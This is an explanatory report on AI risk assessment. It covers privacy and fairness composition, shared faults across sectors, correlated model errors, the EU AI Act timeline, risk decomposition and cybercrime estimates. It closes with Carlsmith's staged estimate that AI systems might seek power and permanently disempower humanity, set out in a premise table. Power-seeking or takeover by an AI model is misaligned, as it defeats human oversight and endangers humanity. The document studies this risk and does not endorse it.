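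Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much the answers from a database can reveal about any one person. Suppose the hospital lets researchers ask how many of its patients have diabetes, and adds a little random noise to each answer. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, give the standard definition. Take two databases, D and D′, that are identical except for one patient. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible answers:

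P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

When ε is small, the answers look almost the same whether or not the patient is in the database. The second number, δ, is a small allowance for exceptions.

The privacy losses from several questions add up in a known way. If researchers ask k questions and each answer is (ε, δ)-private, then all the answers together are (kε, kδ)-private. *Concurrent Composition of Differential Privacy* (2021) says that privacy "degrades at most linearly". If ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.001 for each answer, then, leaving δ aside, one patient's data can make any single answer at most 1.11 times as likely. After 30 questions, ε is 3, δ is 0.03, and the limit rises from 1.11 to about 20. That is weak protection, but the hospital can calculate it in advance and stop sooner.

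The simple sum is often too pessimistic. Kairouz and colleagues cite an earlier theorem that lets the analyst accept a little more δ, written δ̃, in return for a smaller ε:

kε(e^ε − 1) + ε√(2k ln(1/δ̃))

For the same 30 questions and δ̃ = 0.03, this lowers ε from 3 to about 1.77 and the factor from 20 to about 6, but raises the total δ to 0.06. Kairouz and colleagues then found the exact limit and constructed a series of procedures that reaches it. Researchers are still working on tighter limits for cases where the analyst knows more about each procedure, as in *Composition Theorems for Multiple Differential Privacy Constraints* (2026).

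These theorems allow a researcher to choose each question after seeing the earlier answers. *Composition in Differential Privacy for General Granularity Notions (Long Version)* (2023) finds that this does not weaken the bound, and that assuming the procedures are independent would not improve it. But each answer needs fresh noise. If the hospital added the same random number to "how many patients have diabetes?" and to "how many patients other than Mr Jones have diabetes?", anyone could subtract one answer from the other and learn whether Mr Jones has it. The theorems also cover only this kind of leak, so they would not help if the letter assistant copied one patient's diagnosis into another patient's letter.

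Results about fairness combine much less reliably. *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) starts from individual fairness, which requires that people who are similar for the purposes of a task have similar chances of each outcome. Its main example is online advertising, where a job advertiser and a household goods advertiser compete for one space on a page.

Suppose Ann and Ben are equally qualified, and the jobs advertiser bids to reach each of them 80% of the time. The household advertiser bids for Ann 75% of the time and for Ben 25%, because Ann buys more household goods. Each advertiser treats similar people alike for its own purpose. But if the household advertiser wins whenever both bid, Ann sees the job advertisement 0.25 × 0.80 = 20% of the time, and Ben sees it 0.75 × 0.80 = 60%. Neither advertiser could find this difference by checking its own bids.

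Changing the rule for ties would not solve this in general. Dwork and Ilvento prove that for any two nontrivial tasks, there are classifiers that are fair separately but unfair when the tasks compete, under any such rule. The proof does not show how common this failure is. They also cite field studies of advertising, including one in which an advertisement meant to be gender-neutral reached people unevenly because other advertisers were competing for some groups.

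The platform can fix this by picking one of the two advertisers at random and inviting only that one to bid. With even odds, Ann and Ben would each see the job advertisement 40% of the time. The advertisers don't need to coordinate or change anything, but the platform shows fewer advertisements. With the invented numbers, the average total for Ann and Ben falls from 1.8 advertisements to 1.3.

Group fairness, which compares averages between groups, can also give misleading results. In one of Dwork and Ilvento's examples, every member of group B has a 75% chance of passing a selection. Half of group A is certain to pass and the other half has a 50% chance, so A's average is also 75%. If everyone tries twice and needs to pass only once, B's rate rises to 93.75% but A's rises only to 87.5%, so the selection no longer meets the group fairness standard. Dwork and Ilvento regard this failure as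 partly a technicality, because the second attempt narrowed the differences between individuals' chances of passing and widened none.

A misleading pass is more worrying. Suppose the jobs advertiser notices that it is reaching too few women and raises its bids for women in general. It still loses new mothers to the household advertiser, which pays most for them, but it reaches enough other women that the averages for men and women match. An auditor who compared only men with women would approve the result. The employer might not be able to find the problem, since it may not be allowed to collect data on who has children.

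Dwork and Ilvento conclude that testing components separately cannot reliably show whether a system is fair, because a careful designer can also build a fair system from parts that seem unfair. They find some conditions under which combining fair parts keeps the system fair. For example, suppose a group of colleges together treats applicants fairly and gives each of them at least an even chance of a place somewhere. Adding another fair college that also gives everyone at least an even chance keeps the whole group fair. An assessor could check those conditions college by college without studying the whole system again.

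Assessors have no comparable rule for the safety of general-purpose models. People can misuse models in combination even when each model is safe on its own. A developer's finding that its model is safe is therefore evidence only about that model, so the hospital needs separate evidence about the model combined with any software the hospital connects to it.

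## Dividing a general-purpose model by use and by sector

The hospital knows what the letter assistant is for, but the developer of the underlying model cannot specify the model's purpose as precisely. One way to address this is to divide the model by use or by sector, so that a health regulator assesses the letters and a banking regulator assesses the replies to complaints.

The argument against relying on this has five premises:

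1. Assessing a component requires a stated use.
2. A general-purpose model has no closed list of uses.
3. Even a complete list would leave out faults that all the uses share.
4. It would also leave out what the uses do to one another, since one sector's output is another's input.
5. Uses and capabilities change after release.

According to the argument, if all five premises hold, even accurate results for every sector put no limit on the total risk. Each premise faces a serious objection, and the conclusion is true only in a weaker form.

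### Stated uses and open-ended lists

To estimate how likely a harm is, an assessor needs a unit of use over which to count failures. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites an American aviation limit under which a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Flight-hours are a natural unit because aircraft have a known purpose, but a language model has no such unit because it has many uses, and the harm from an error depends on the use. A made-up dose may kill a patient if it appears in a discharge letter, but it hurts nobody in a crime novel. Safety standards therefore start from the intended use, and Ziosi and colleagues point out that most AI standards predate general-purpose models.

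However, developers do assess their models without naming a use. They test for a particular ability, such as breaking into computer networks, and set a "capability threshold" at which they must add safeguards. This is reasonable for the few abilities that would be dangerous in almost any setting. But Ziosi and colleagues object that thresholds use capability as a stand-in for risk, capturing whether harm is possible but often neglecting the circumstances that determine how likely it is. Thresholds are also a poor guide to harms that do not show up in a model's performance, such as violations of fundamental rights. An assessor can therefore screen a model for extreme dangers without a stated use, but needs one to work out the risk of wrong doses or unfair marks.

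A list of uses would have to include misuse that the maker could reasonably foresee. Ziosi and colleagues call the methods for identifying such misuse immature, because what a model can do depends on its instructions and on the software around it. Most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically. Customers also retrain models for their own purposes, which makes them partly producers and leaves it unclear who should write the list.

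Assessors may not need a complete list of uses if they can group the uses into families and test each family once. Grouping by task, such as drafting, summarising or translating, would put summarising a patient's record with summarising a football match, even though the harm depends mostly on the setting. Grouping by sector avoids this problem. The risk management framework of NIST, the US standards agency, allows for "use-case profiles" for fields such as finance and health care, but these help only in fields where someone has written one. A developer could also make the list complete on paper by banning every unlisted use by contract, but someone would still have to find out what customers actually did.

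The developer faces this difficulty. The hospital's own list has only one entry, so the first two premises are not objections to assessing the letter assistant by itself.

### Ten sectors and one fault

Suppose ten sectors use the same model, and a competent regulator in each one finds a 1% chance per year that the model will cause a serious failure there. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) If N is the number of sectors that fail in a year and the failures are independent, the chance of five or more is:

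P(N ≥ 5) = Σ C(10, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(10−k), summed from k = 5 to k = 10

This comes to about 0.000000024, or 2 in 100 million. Nearly all of it is the probability of exactly five failures. There are 252 ways to choose five sectors out of ten, and each has a probability of about 1 in 10 billion.

Suppose instead that the whole risk comes from a single fault in the model, which causes a failure in every sector if it causes one in any. All ten sectors then have a 1% chance of failing together, which is about 400,000 times higher. No regulator would see a difference, because the risk in each sector is still 1%.

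The middle column of the table shows a less extreme case, in which a tenth of each sector's risk comes from a shared fault and the rest from causes specific to that sector.

| | Independent failures | A tenth of the risk shared | Fully shared fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected failures per year | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 9.6% | 8.7% | 1% |
| Chance of five or more failures | 0.0000024% | 0.1% | 1% |

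In the bottom row, the shared risk makes a joint failure about 40,000 times as likely as it would be if the sectors failed independently, even though only a tenth of each sector's risk is shared.

A good safety record would not reveal the risk of all sectors failing at once. The chance of ten years without a failure in any sector is about 37% if failures are independent and about 90% if the sectors fully share a fault, so a clean decade is more likely when that risk is present.

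The table also shows that the argument's conclusion is too strong. Expected failures add up whether or not the failures are linked, so if all ten figures of 1% are correct, the average is 0.1 failures a year. The chance of five or more failures in a year can then be at most 2%, because a higher chance would push the average above 0.1. But the sector results don't show where between zero and 2% the true figure lies.

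This matters when simultaneous failures do more damage than the same failures would separately. Suppose a failure in one sector causes one unit of loss, but ten at once cause 50 because the sectors can no longer help one another. The average yearly loss is then about 0.1 units if failures are independent and 0.5 if the fault is fully shared. If ten simultaneous failures caused only ten units of loss, the average would be 0.1 either way, and adding up the sector results would measure expected loss adequately.

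There is also a case for sharing one model across sectors. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) conclude that having all employers rank job applicants with one algorithm is less harmful than critics suppose, partly because the number of jobs is fixed. If there are 100 applicants for 90 jobs, ten people go without a job however many algorithms the employers use. That reasoning does not apply to safety, since the number of patients who come to harm is not fixed. But they also argue that discrimination and other faults may be easier to find and remove when outcomes depend on a single algorithm, which is relevant to safety too. A developer who repairs the shared model repairs it for all ten sectors, whereas ten separate models might need ten repairs.

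This helps less when the fault does damage quickly. If the model tends to omit stopped drugs from a hospital's letters, the hospital may notice the pattern in time for the developer to correct it everywhere. If an attacker finds instructions that bypass the model's safeguards, the damage could spread through several sectors before anyone traces the cause.

### Whether a second supplier helps

A regulator might try to restore independence by making sectors buy their models from different developers. Several groups have tested how often models from different developers make the same mistakes.

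Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models that both get a question wrong choose the same wrong answer. They used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one hosted by the company Hugging Face (349 models, about 12,000 questions) and the other Stanford's Helm (71 models, about 14,000 questions). On Helm, where each question has three wrong options, two models choosing at random would match 33% of the time, and the average across pairs was 60%. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, random choice would give about 13%, and the average was 42%.

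Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when their companies and designs differed. Two models on Helm, one from Google and one from a company called Writer, chose the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two. A bank and a hospital that bought those models would believe they had different suppliers. Ziosi and colleagues note that the industry has no standard way to list what an AI product depends on, so neither could easily check.

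Random choice is a low baseline for agreement between models, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and some questions are harder. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), one of whom had worked on the 2025 study, make this objection in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. They reanalysed data from the same two leaderboards with a method from psychological testing, which gives each question a difficulty and each model an ability, and then predicts how often two models would agree if nothing else linked them. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs agreed slightly less often than predicted.

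Jo and colleagues also found that their method can hide a real link. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, which probably have a lot in common, the correlations fell to the level of noise, because the method treated every shared mistake as a sign of a hard question. The correlations returned as they added models from other companies. They therefore leave the Helm result undecided. In the Hugging Face data, some correlation remains and seems to depend on who built the models.

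The cause of the agreement matters less to a safety assessor than to a researcher, because two models that both fail on hard cases still fail together. As with the hazy photographs in the eye clinic, multiplying the two models' error rates will understate the risk unless the assessor can separate out the hard cases.

Newer models show the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models to judge which of two responses was better, using pairs for which they had a trusted answer. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three developers, were each right 91% to 93% of the time on one set of 400 pairs. But their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. If two independent judges were each wrong 8% of the time, both would be wrong in 0.64% of cases. At 7.7 times that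 rate, both would be wrong in about 5% of cases, so the second judge would miss most of the first one's errors.

A correlation ρ (the Greek letter rho) can be turned into an equivalent number of independent sources:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For the three judges, this gives 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or the equivalent of about 1.4 independent judges. Ten weaker judges, made from five freely available models with two styles of instruction each, had a correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to 3.5 independent judges. Mixing strong and weak models added more independence than changing the developer, because the two groups shared few errors. Hossain and colleagues also adjusted for difficulty, and the correlation among the strong models barely changed on this set. However, they measured difficulty by how the weaker models did, which may not reflect what is hard for a strong model.

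Copies of one model are even less independent. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten agents running on the same model bet on the answers to questions and were worth only about 1.4 independent forecasters. All ten were right or all ten were wrong far more often than they would have been if they were independent, much as in the last column of the ten-sector table. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models made rough numerical estimates. The errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.59 for answers from two different models. Switching to another model therefore helps, but even thirty different models with a correlation of 0.59 would be worth fewer than two independent ones.

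Some published correlations between models' errors exaggerate the problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 among three older models that forecast 568 events. It defines error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every forecaster. Two people forecasting independently would therefore also have correlated errors if the same events surprised them both.

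A customer could look for models that differ in more than name. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models by how well a compression program could shrink their answers together, which indicates how many patterns the texts share. They then counted shared wrong answers on ten unrelated sets of tests, adjusting for how tempting each wrong answer was. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is the maximum, the most similar pairs scored 0.167 and the least similar 0.086. Choosing dissimilar models might roughly halve the agreement above chance, but would not remove it.

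Taking a majority vote among models does not remove the errors they share. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4%, but a court taking the vote would have had no way to tell which one.

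These studies give several models the same question, whereas in the ten-sector example the hospital and the court give one model different questions. A faulty update or a new method of attack could affect both at once, but a gap in the model's knowledge of heart drugs would not affect the court. The studies are good evidence that a second supplier does not guarantee independence, but they do not show which column of the table is closest to reality.

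### When one sector's output is another's input

Suppose a discharge letter wrongly states that a patient cannot work until spring. She attaches it to a complaint about loan charges, and the bank's assistant repeats the claim in its reply. The dispute goes to court, where another assistant summarises both letters. The judge sees that both contain the claim and may take the bank's letter as confirmation of the medical one. The bank's and the court's assistants both reported their input faithfully, so an assessment of either one alone would find nothing wrong.

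One can fairly object that this problem is not new, since mistakes passed between institutions in this way long before AI and regulators already have rules about which documents an institution may rely on. A banking regulator could require banks to treat every medical letter as unverified. But the bank's assessor still needs to know how often the letters that reach the bank are wrong, and only the hospital can measure that.

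Checking the document, the usual remedy, may also be less effective than it looks. If the bank checks the letter with an AI system, that system may run on the same model that wrote the letter. Kim and colleagues tested models that marked other models' answers. Each judging model overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. In some cases the overrating was especially large for models from the judge's own company. Leaderboard data cannot show how often errors cross from one sector to another.

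### Changes after release

A regulator's finding applies to a particular version of the model doing a particular job, and both can change. The developer may release a new version. The hospital may connect the model to its appointment system, or a doctor may start asking it which patients are well enough to go home. That last change needs no engineering, and people outside the ward might never hear of it.

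Regulators of other products already require a new assessment when a maker significantly alters a product. The hospital could also ask the developer to keep one version available so that its test results stay valid. Both measures help with changes to the model, but changes in use are harder to catch because the product on the screen stays the same.

Frequent small changes cause a further problem. Ziosi and colleagues observe that many developers now judge a model by its "marginal risk", the risk it adds compared with a baseline such as the company's previous model or a competitor's. If the baseline keeps moving, the total risk can rise unnoticed. Suppose each version raises the risk by 5% (an invented figure) and a regulator compares it only with the version before. Each increase looks tolerable, but after fifteen versions the risk has doubled. A regulator can avoid this by always comparing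 with a fixed limit, so the problem comes from moving baselines and not from sector assessment itself.

### The case for sector regulators

Harm from a model occurs in a particular use, such as when a patient takes the wrong drug or a pupil gets the wrong mark. Whoever deploys the model could state that use, even though the developer may be unable to list every use. If each customer had to assess its own use, the lack of a complete list would matter much less.

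Sector regulators also know things that AI specialists do not. A health regulator knows which dosing errors kill, how often human doctors make them and which ones a pharmacist is likely to catch. It may have the power to inspect hospitals, and it already has channels for hearing about accidents. A new AI regulator would have to learn all this for every field at once. The United Kingdom has leaned towards regulating AI by sector, while the European Union has leaned towards regulating it by level of risk.

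Sector safeguards can also stop a shared fault from becoming a shared failure. Suppose the model has a 5% chance per year of developing a fault that reaches all ten sectors, and the safeguards in each sector have an 80% chance of stopping it (again, both numbers are invented). Each sector still has a 1% chance of failure, because 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01. If the safeguards work independently, the chance that at least five of the ten let the fault through is about 3.3%. The yearly chance of five or more failures is then:

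0.05 × 0.033 ≈ 0.0016

Without safeguards, the probability would have been 5%, so the regulators have cut it about thirtyfold without needing to know that the fault was shared. It is still nearly 70,000 times higher than if the failures were independent, and it would be even higher if several sectors used the same model to run their safeguards.

Electricity is the obvious precedent. Its safety depends on two kinds of rules rather than on a list of everything people might plug in. Manufacturers test kettles and ventilators under separate rules for each kind of appliance. Other rules cover the grid, because a blackout stops every appliance at once, including those with no faults. Defenders of sector assessment can reasonably say that appliance rules prevent many deaths and that the people who write them do not need to understand power stations.

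Those rules depend on a stable electricity supply, however. Voltage and frequency stay within known limits, so a kettle that passes its test this year will receive the same kind of electricity next year. If the kettle develops a fault, a fuse can cut it off before it affects anything else. The hospital can partly reproduce these conditions by staying on one version of the model, which is a little like having a fixed voltage, and by checking every draft against the prescribing record, which is a little like having a fuse, though the check catches only errors in drugs and doses.

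The comparison with electricity therefore supports assessing each use, as long as somebody also assesses the shared supply. Sector regulators are badly placed to assess that supply. A health regulator might see a few odd letters and a banking regulator a few odd replies, but neither would have enough cases to suspect the model. Hedden and Raghavan's point that a shared fault is easier to find is true only if someone can compare cases from different sectors.

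### The EU AI Act as a practical test

The European Union built its AI law around uses and later added duties for models. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, trace the original approach to a policy paper of February 2020, in which the European Commission proposed to judge an application by its sector and intended use. The Commission kept this approach in its draft law of April 2021, although OpenAI had released GPT-3, a language model with no particular purpose, ten months earlier. Under the draft, a system's intended purpose helped to decide whether it counted as high-risk, which determined the safety requirements it had to meet.

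According to Boine and Rolnick, policymakers recognised the gap after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and added rules for general-purpose AI to the AI Act late in the process. They compare the result to fitting a square peg into a round hole, because the rest of the text assumed that every system had an end use. They were writing about a June 2023 draft, but the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) still distinguishes providers of AI systems from providers of general-purpose models.

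The amendments come from the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026 and changed the timetable. The dates in this table follow Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), and the original deadlines follow National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) and FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

| Rule | What it attaches to | Date |
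|---|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as social scoring and manipulation | Practices | Since 2 February 2025 |
| Technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training content | General-purpose models | Since 2 August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| Telling users that they are dealing with AI, marking synthetic content and disclosing deepfakes | Systems | Since 2 August 2026, but 2 December 2026 for machine-readable marking by older generative systems |
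| Bans on systems that generate non-consensual sexual imagery or child sexual abuse material | Systems | From 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk rules for listed uses such as recruitment, credit assessment, education and justice | Intended use | Postponed from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk rules for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | Product and intended use | Postponed from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 |

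The largest general-purpose models also carry duties to deal with systemic risk, a term with several meanings, and the Omnibus did not delay these.

At the end of 2026, the rules for models therefore apply, but the main rules for intended uses, which the drafters wrote first, do not. The European Commission attributes the delay to the European standards bodies, which missed their August 2025 deadline for the technical standards that companies would need. The delay had little to do with the weaknesses of intended use as an idea. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says that Brussels mainly gained time. She objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and postponing those demands does not reduce them.

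In the invented examples, the retinal classifier is a medical device, so the Act's high-risk rules would apply to it from August 2028. The school's essay marker and the court's summaries fall in areas listed for December 2027, although the details of each use would decide whether the rules applied. That list covers decisions about credit but not answering complaints at a bank. The letter assistant is the least clear case, because its status probably depends on whether it counts as a medical device. The same fault could affect all four uses of the general-purpose model, but the law may treat them in three different ways.

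Ziosi and colleagues warn that sorting by use may also lead companies to define a system so that it falls into a less demanding category. Timing can matter too, because under the amended rules a high-risk system already on the market when the new duties begin comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. Systems that public authorities use are treated separately. A recruitment tool launched in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the high-risk rules for years, depending largely on whether replacing the model inside it counted as a significant design change.

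The Act's history is good evidence for the first two premises, since lawmakers who began by regulating intended uses found they had no place for a model without one. It is weaker evidence about shared faults, because a legislature's decision to regulate models does not show how often faults spread between sectors, and the model rules have not applied for long. But the new structure does put some responsibility at the level of the model, where a shared fault would arise. The developer has to document the model, and the EU's AI Office can demand information and carry out inspections. The Omnibus also made that office the sole supervisor of certain systems built on general-purpose models. For those systems, one authority could in principle connect an odd letter in a hospital with an odd reply from a bank.

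## Breaking a risk into steps and estimating each

An assessor who cannot list every use of a general-purpose model, or see how it works inside, can treat the model as a whole and break a possible accident into steps. The assessor picks a harmful outcome, works out which events would have to happen for it to occur, and estimates how likely each one is.

Engineers call this probabilistic risk assessment. It became prominent during the Apollo space programme, according to *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025). Nuclear engineers now use it to find the sequences of events that could damage a reactor's core. Its tools include fault trees and event trees. An event tree runs forward from a starting event and branches wherever a safeguard can work or fail.

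### The calculation and two ways to get it wrong

Suppose the starting event is an update that leaves the general-purpose model with a fault, so that the letter assistant lists drugs the hospital has stopped as if the patient should still take them. The fault harms a patient only if it gets past the developer's tests, the hospital's tests, the doctor who signs the letter, the family doctor and the pharmacist. If A₁ means that the first check misses the fault, A₂ that the second does, and so on, then:

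P(harm) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × P(A₃ | A₁, A₂) × P(A₄ | A₁ to A₃) × P(A₅ | A₁ to A₄)

The upright bar means "given that".

Suppose that each check, tried on all faults of this kind, misses half of them (all the numbers in this example are invented). Multiplying gives 0.5⁵ = 0.031, or about 3%. But the formula asks how often the hospital's tests miss faults that the developer's tests have already missed, and those are mostly the subtle ones. If each later check misses 80% of them, the answer is:

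0.5 × 0.8⁴ = 0.205

That is about 20%, more than six times higher. Each later check still misses 50% of faults overall, because it misses only 20% of the faults that the developer would have caught. An assessor could therefore measure all five rates correctly and still get the wrong answer.

Dependence can also lower the risk. If a scare at another hospital had made everyone more careful, each later check might miss only 20% of the faults that got past the developer, and the estimate would fall below 0.1%.

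The second mistake is to leave out a path. Suppose the hospital also gives patients a copy of the letter, and there is a 50% chance that a patient follows a wrong copy and takes tablets left over at home. A wrong letter leaves the hospital with probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.32. The family doctor and the pharmacist then both miss the error with probability 0.64. If the two paths are otherwise unrelated, the chance of harm by at least one of them is:

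0.32 × [1 − (0.36 × 0.5)] = 0.262

| | Every check misses half, whatever came before | Later checks miss 80% of what the developer missed |
|---|---|---|
| Family doctor and pharmacist only | 3% | 20% |
| Patient's copy included | 8% | 26% |

Leaving out a path can only make the total too low.

Assessors also need to account for how uncertainty in each step affects the final estimate. They usually give each step a range and run a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a value from each range, multiplies the values and repeats this thousands of times. If each of the five rates could lie anywhere between 30% and 70%, the product could be as low as 0.2% or as high as 17%. Such extremes are rare when the errors in the estimates are unrelated, because overestimates for some steps tend to offset underestimates for others. They are much more likely when one optimistic person has estimated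 all five rates.

### Adapting the method to AI

Wisakanto and colleagues chose this approach because it gives assessors an orderly way to estimate rare disasters from limited data. They had to adapt it for AI, partly because neural networks, unlike power grids, do not split into parts with known failure rates. Their method must also handle systems with little history and many possible harms. They put breadth first, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. A spreadsheet guides the assessor through the assessment.

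The assessor first chooses how deep to go and records the system's version, its safeguards and the period the assessment covers. The assessor then goes through a list of the system's "aspects", which are properties of the whole system rather than parts of it. The four groups of aspects are the system's capabilities, its knowledge, what its surroundings let it do (such as access patient records), and the areas of life it could affect. For each aspect, the assessor asks what harm would become possible if that aspect were as strong as it plausibly could be while the others stayed the same.

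The assessor looks for harm from both what the system does well and what it does badly. Wisakanto and colleagues think assessors often overlook harm that comes from a combination of the two. For example, the letter assistant writes fluently but may make mistakes about drugs that have been stopped, and the fluency makes those mistakes harder to spot.

Each danger then becomes a scenario, with a chain of steps between the aspect and the harm. The assessor can build the chain forwards from the aspect or backwards from the harm, and doing both helps to expose gaps. To find how likely the scenario is, the assessor estimates each step given the earlier ones. Wisakanto and colleagues give this simplified version:

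P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misused | exists) × P(harm | misused)

Test results can inform the estimate for a step. If testers get past a safety filter in 30% of attempts, the assessor considers how closely the test resembled real use and treats the 30% as partial evidence.

The assessor places the result in one of nine likelihood bands. The highest covers odds between 1:1 and 1:10, and the lowest covers odds of less than one in a trillion. Six severity levels cover deaths, economic damage and other harms. The wide bands discourage false precision, but assessors can still make the two mistakes above. In the letter example, 20% falls in the top likelihood band, while 3% falls in a lower one.

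In more thorough versions of the assessment, the assessor also looks for interactions by taking the aspects in pairs and asking whether one could make the other more dangerous. A separate list describes ways harm spreads, such as small harms building up or many organisations relying on similar models. There are too many combinations of three or more aspects to search, so for those the assessor relies on known or imagined threats. This partly answers the criticism that decomposition ignores interactions, though it still depends on somebody thinking of them.

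Finally, a table converts each pair of severity and likelihood levels into a risk level from 0 to 9. When team members disagree, they compare their reasons and keep the highest estimate that remains. The report card shows the highest risk level for each group of aspects and for the whole system.

Using the highest level avoids averaging away a serious danger, but it doesn't add risks together. If a system had 100 unrelated scenarios of equal severity, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening, the chance of at least one happening would be about 10%. The report card would show the same level as for a system with only one of those scenarios. The spreadsheet also produces a grid that counts the scenarios at each level, and Wisakanto and colleagues tell readers to consult it.

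They also concede that the estimates may not be perfectly reproducible and that the method cannot deal fully with dangers nobody has thought of. At publication, the spreadsheet was an early version in its first user tests, so there was little evidence on whether two teams would reach the same levels.

### Estimating the risk from AI-enabled cybercrime

Cybercrime is more promising for numerical estimates because it has many past cases. Regulators also need a common unit, since developers describe their thresholds for dangerous capability in very different terms. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) collects some thresholds that contain figures. Magic's refers to a tenfold fall in the cost of attacks and xAI's refers to more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, so readers can't tell from them which company is stricter.

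Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, propose translating such thresholds into expected harm per year. For each kind of attack:

expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

The harm that AI adds is the total harm with AI minus the total without it. As an invented example, suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 2% succeed and each success costs $500,000, for a total of $10 million. If AI raises both the attempts and the success rate by half, to 1,500 and 3%, the total more than doubles to $22.5 million, so AI has added $12.5 million.

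The chance of success is the product of the probabilities of passing the stages, each estimated on the condition that the earlier stages succeeded. Anterola and colleagues rightly say that this formula does not require the stages to be independent. But they also say that their model neglects correlation between stages and uses the same probabilities for attackers of every skill level. An attacker who gets through the first stage is probably more skilled than average, just as a fault that gets past the developer is probably subtler than average. That attacker would then be more likely to get through the later stages, so the estimated chance of success could be much too low.

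Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, carried out a more detailed study in six steps:

1. They chose nine scenarios that differed in the type of attacker, target and attack.
2. They divided each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance of success and the damage.
3. They estimated each factor for a world without useful AI, from published data and expert review.
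4. They chose two public tests of AI systems' computer security skills as indicators of what an attacker's AI could do.
5. They collected estimates of how each factor would change if attackers had an AI that could solve test tasks of a given difficulty.
6. They combined the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation into a range of yearly losses.

The fifth step is the weakest, because no data link a test score to the number of successful crimes. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), explains that the link is too complex to work out directly, so the method relies on expert judgement, as the nuclear industry does. For every figure, each expert gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies within that range. The experts then discuss their reasons and estimate again. In the simulation, Murray and colleagues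 took all the factors from one expert at a time, so if an expert was pessimistic about every factor, the total reflected that.

Estimating each step takes a lot of work. One scenario required 50 estimates from each expert. Murray and colleagues approached 43 specialists, and nine took part, for that scenario only. For the other eight scenarios, they had a language model play five different experts.

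According to the results, the best AI of autumn 2025 raised expected losses in seven of the nine scenarios, and an AI that could complete every test task would raise them further. In some scenarios, AI mainly increased the number of attackers, while in others it improved attackers' chances of success or increased the damage.

In the remaining two scenarios, expected losses fell. The simulated experts thought AI tools might slow down or mislead attackers who used them. But the fall is at least partly a product of the method, because the experts also gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which removed some of the rare, very large losses that had been raising the average.

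Murray and colleagues could compare human and simulated experts on only one scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities differed from the human ones by less than 6% on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The two groups' estimates of the overall increase in risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. Nobody knows which group was closer to the truth. The simulated experts agreed with one another more than the humans did, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because all five ran on the same model.

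The study leaves out how defenders would respond, and its nine scenarios do not add up to the total risk from cybercrime. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, but they consider the results useful for comparisons, such as choosing which defences to strengthen first.

### Carlsmith's estimate and the multiple-stage fallacy

The best-known estimate of this kind concerns a harm that has never happened. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, estimated the chance that AI systems would seek power and permanently disempower humanity by 2070. He divided the argument into six premises and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true.

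| Premise | Probability given the earlier ones | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build, at a feasible cost, highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand their situation | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
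| Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

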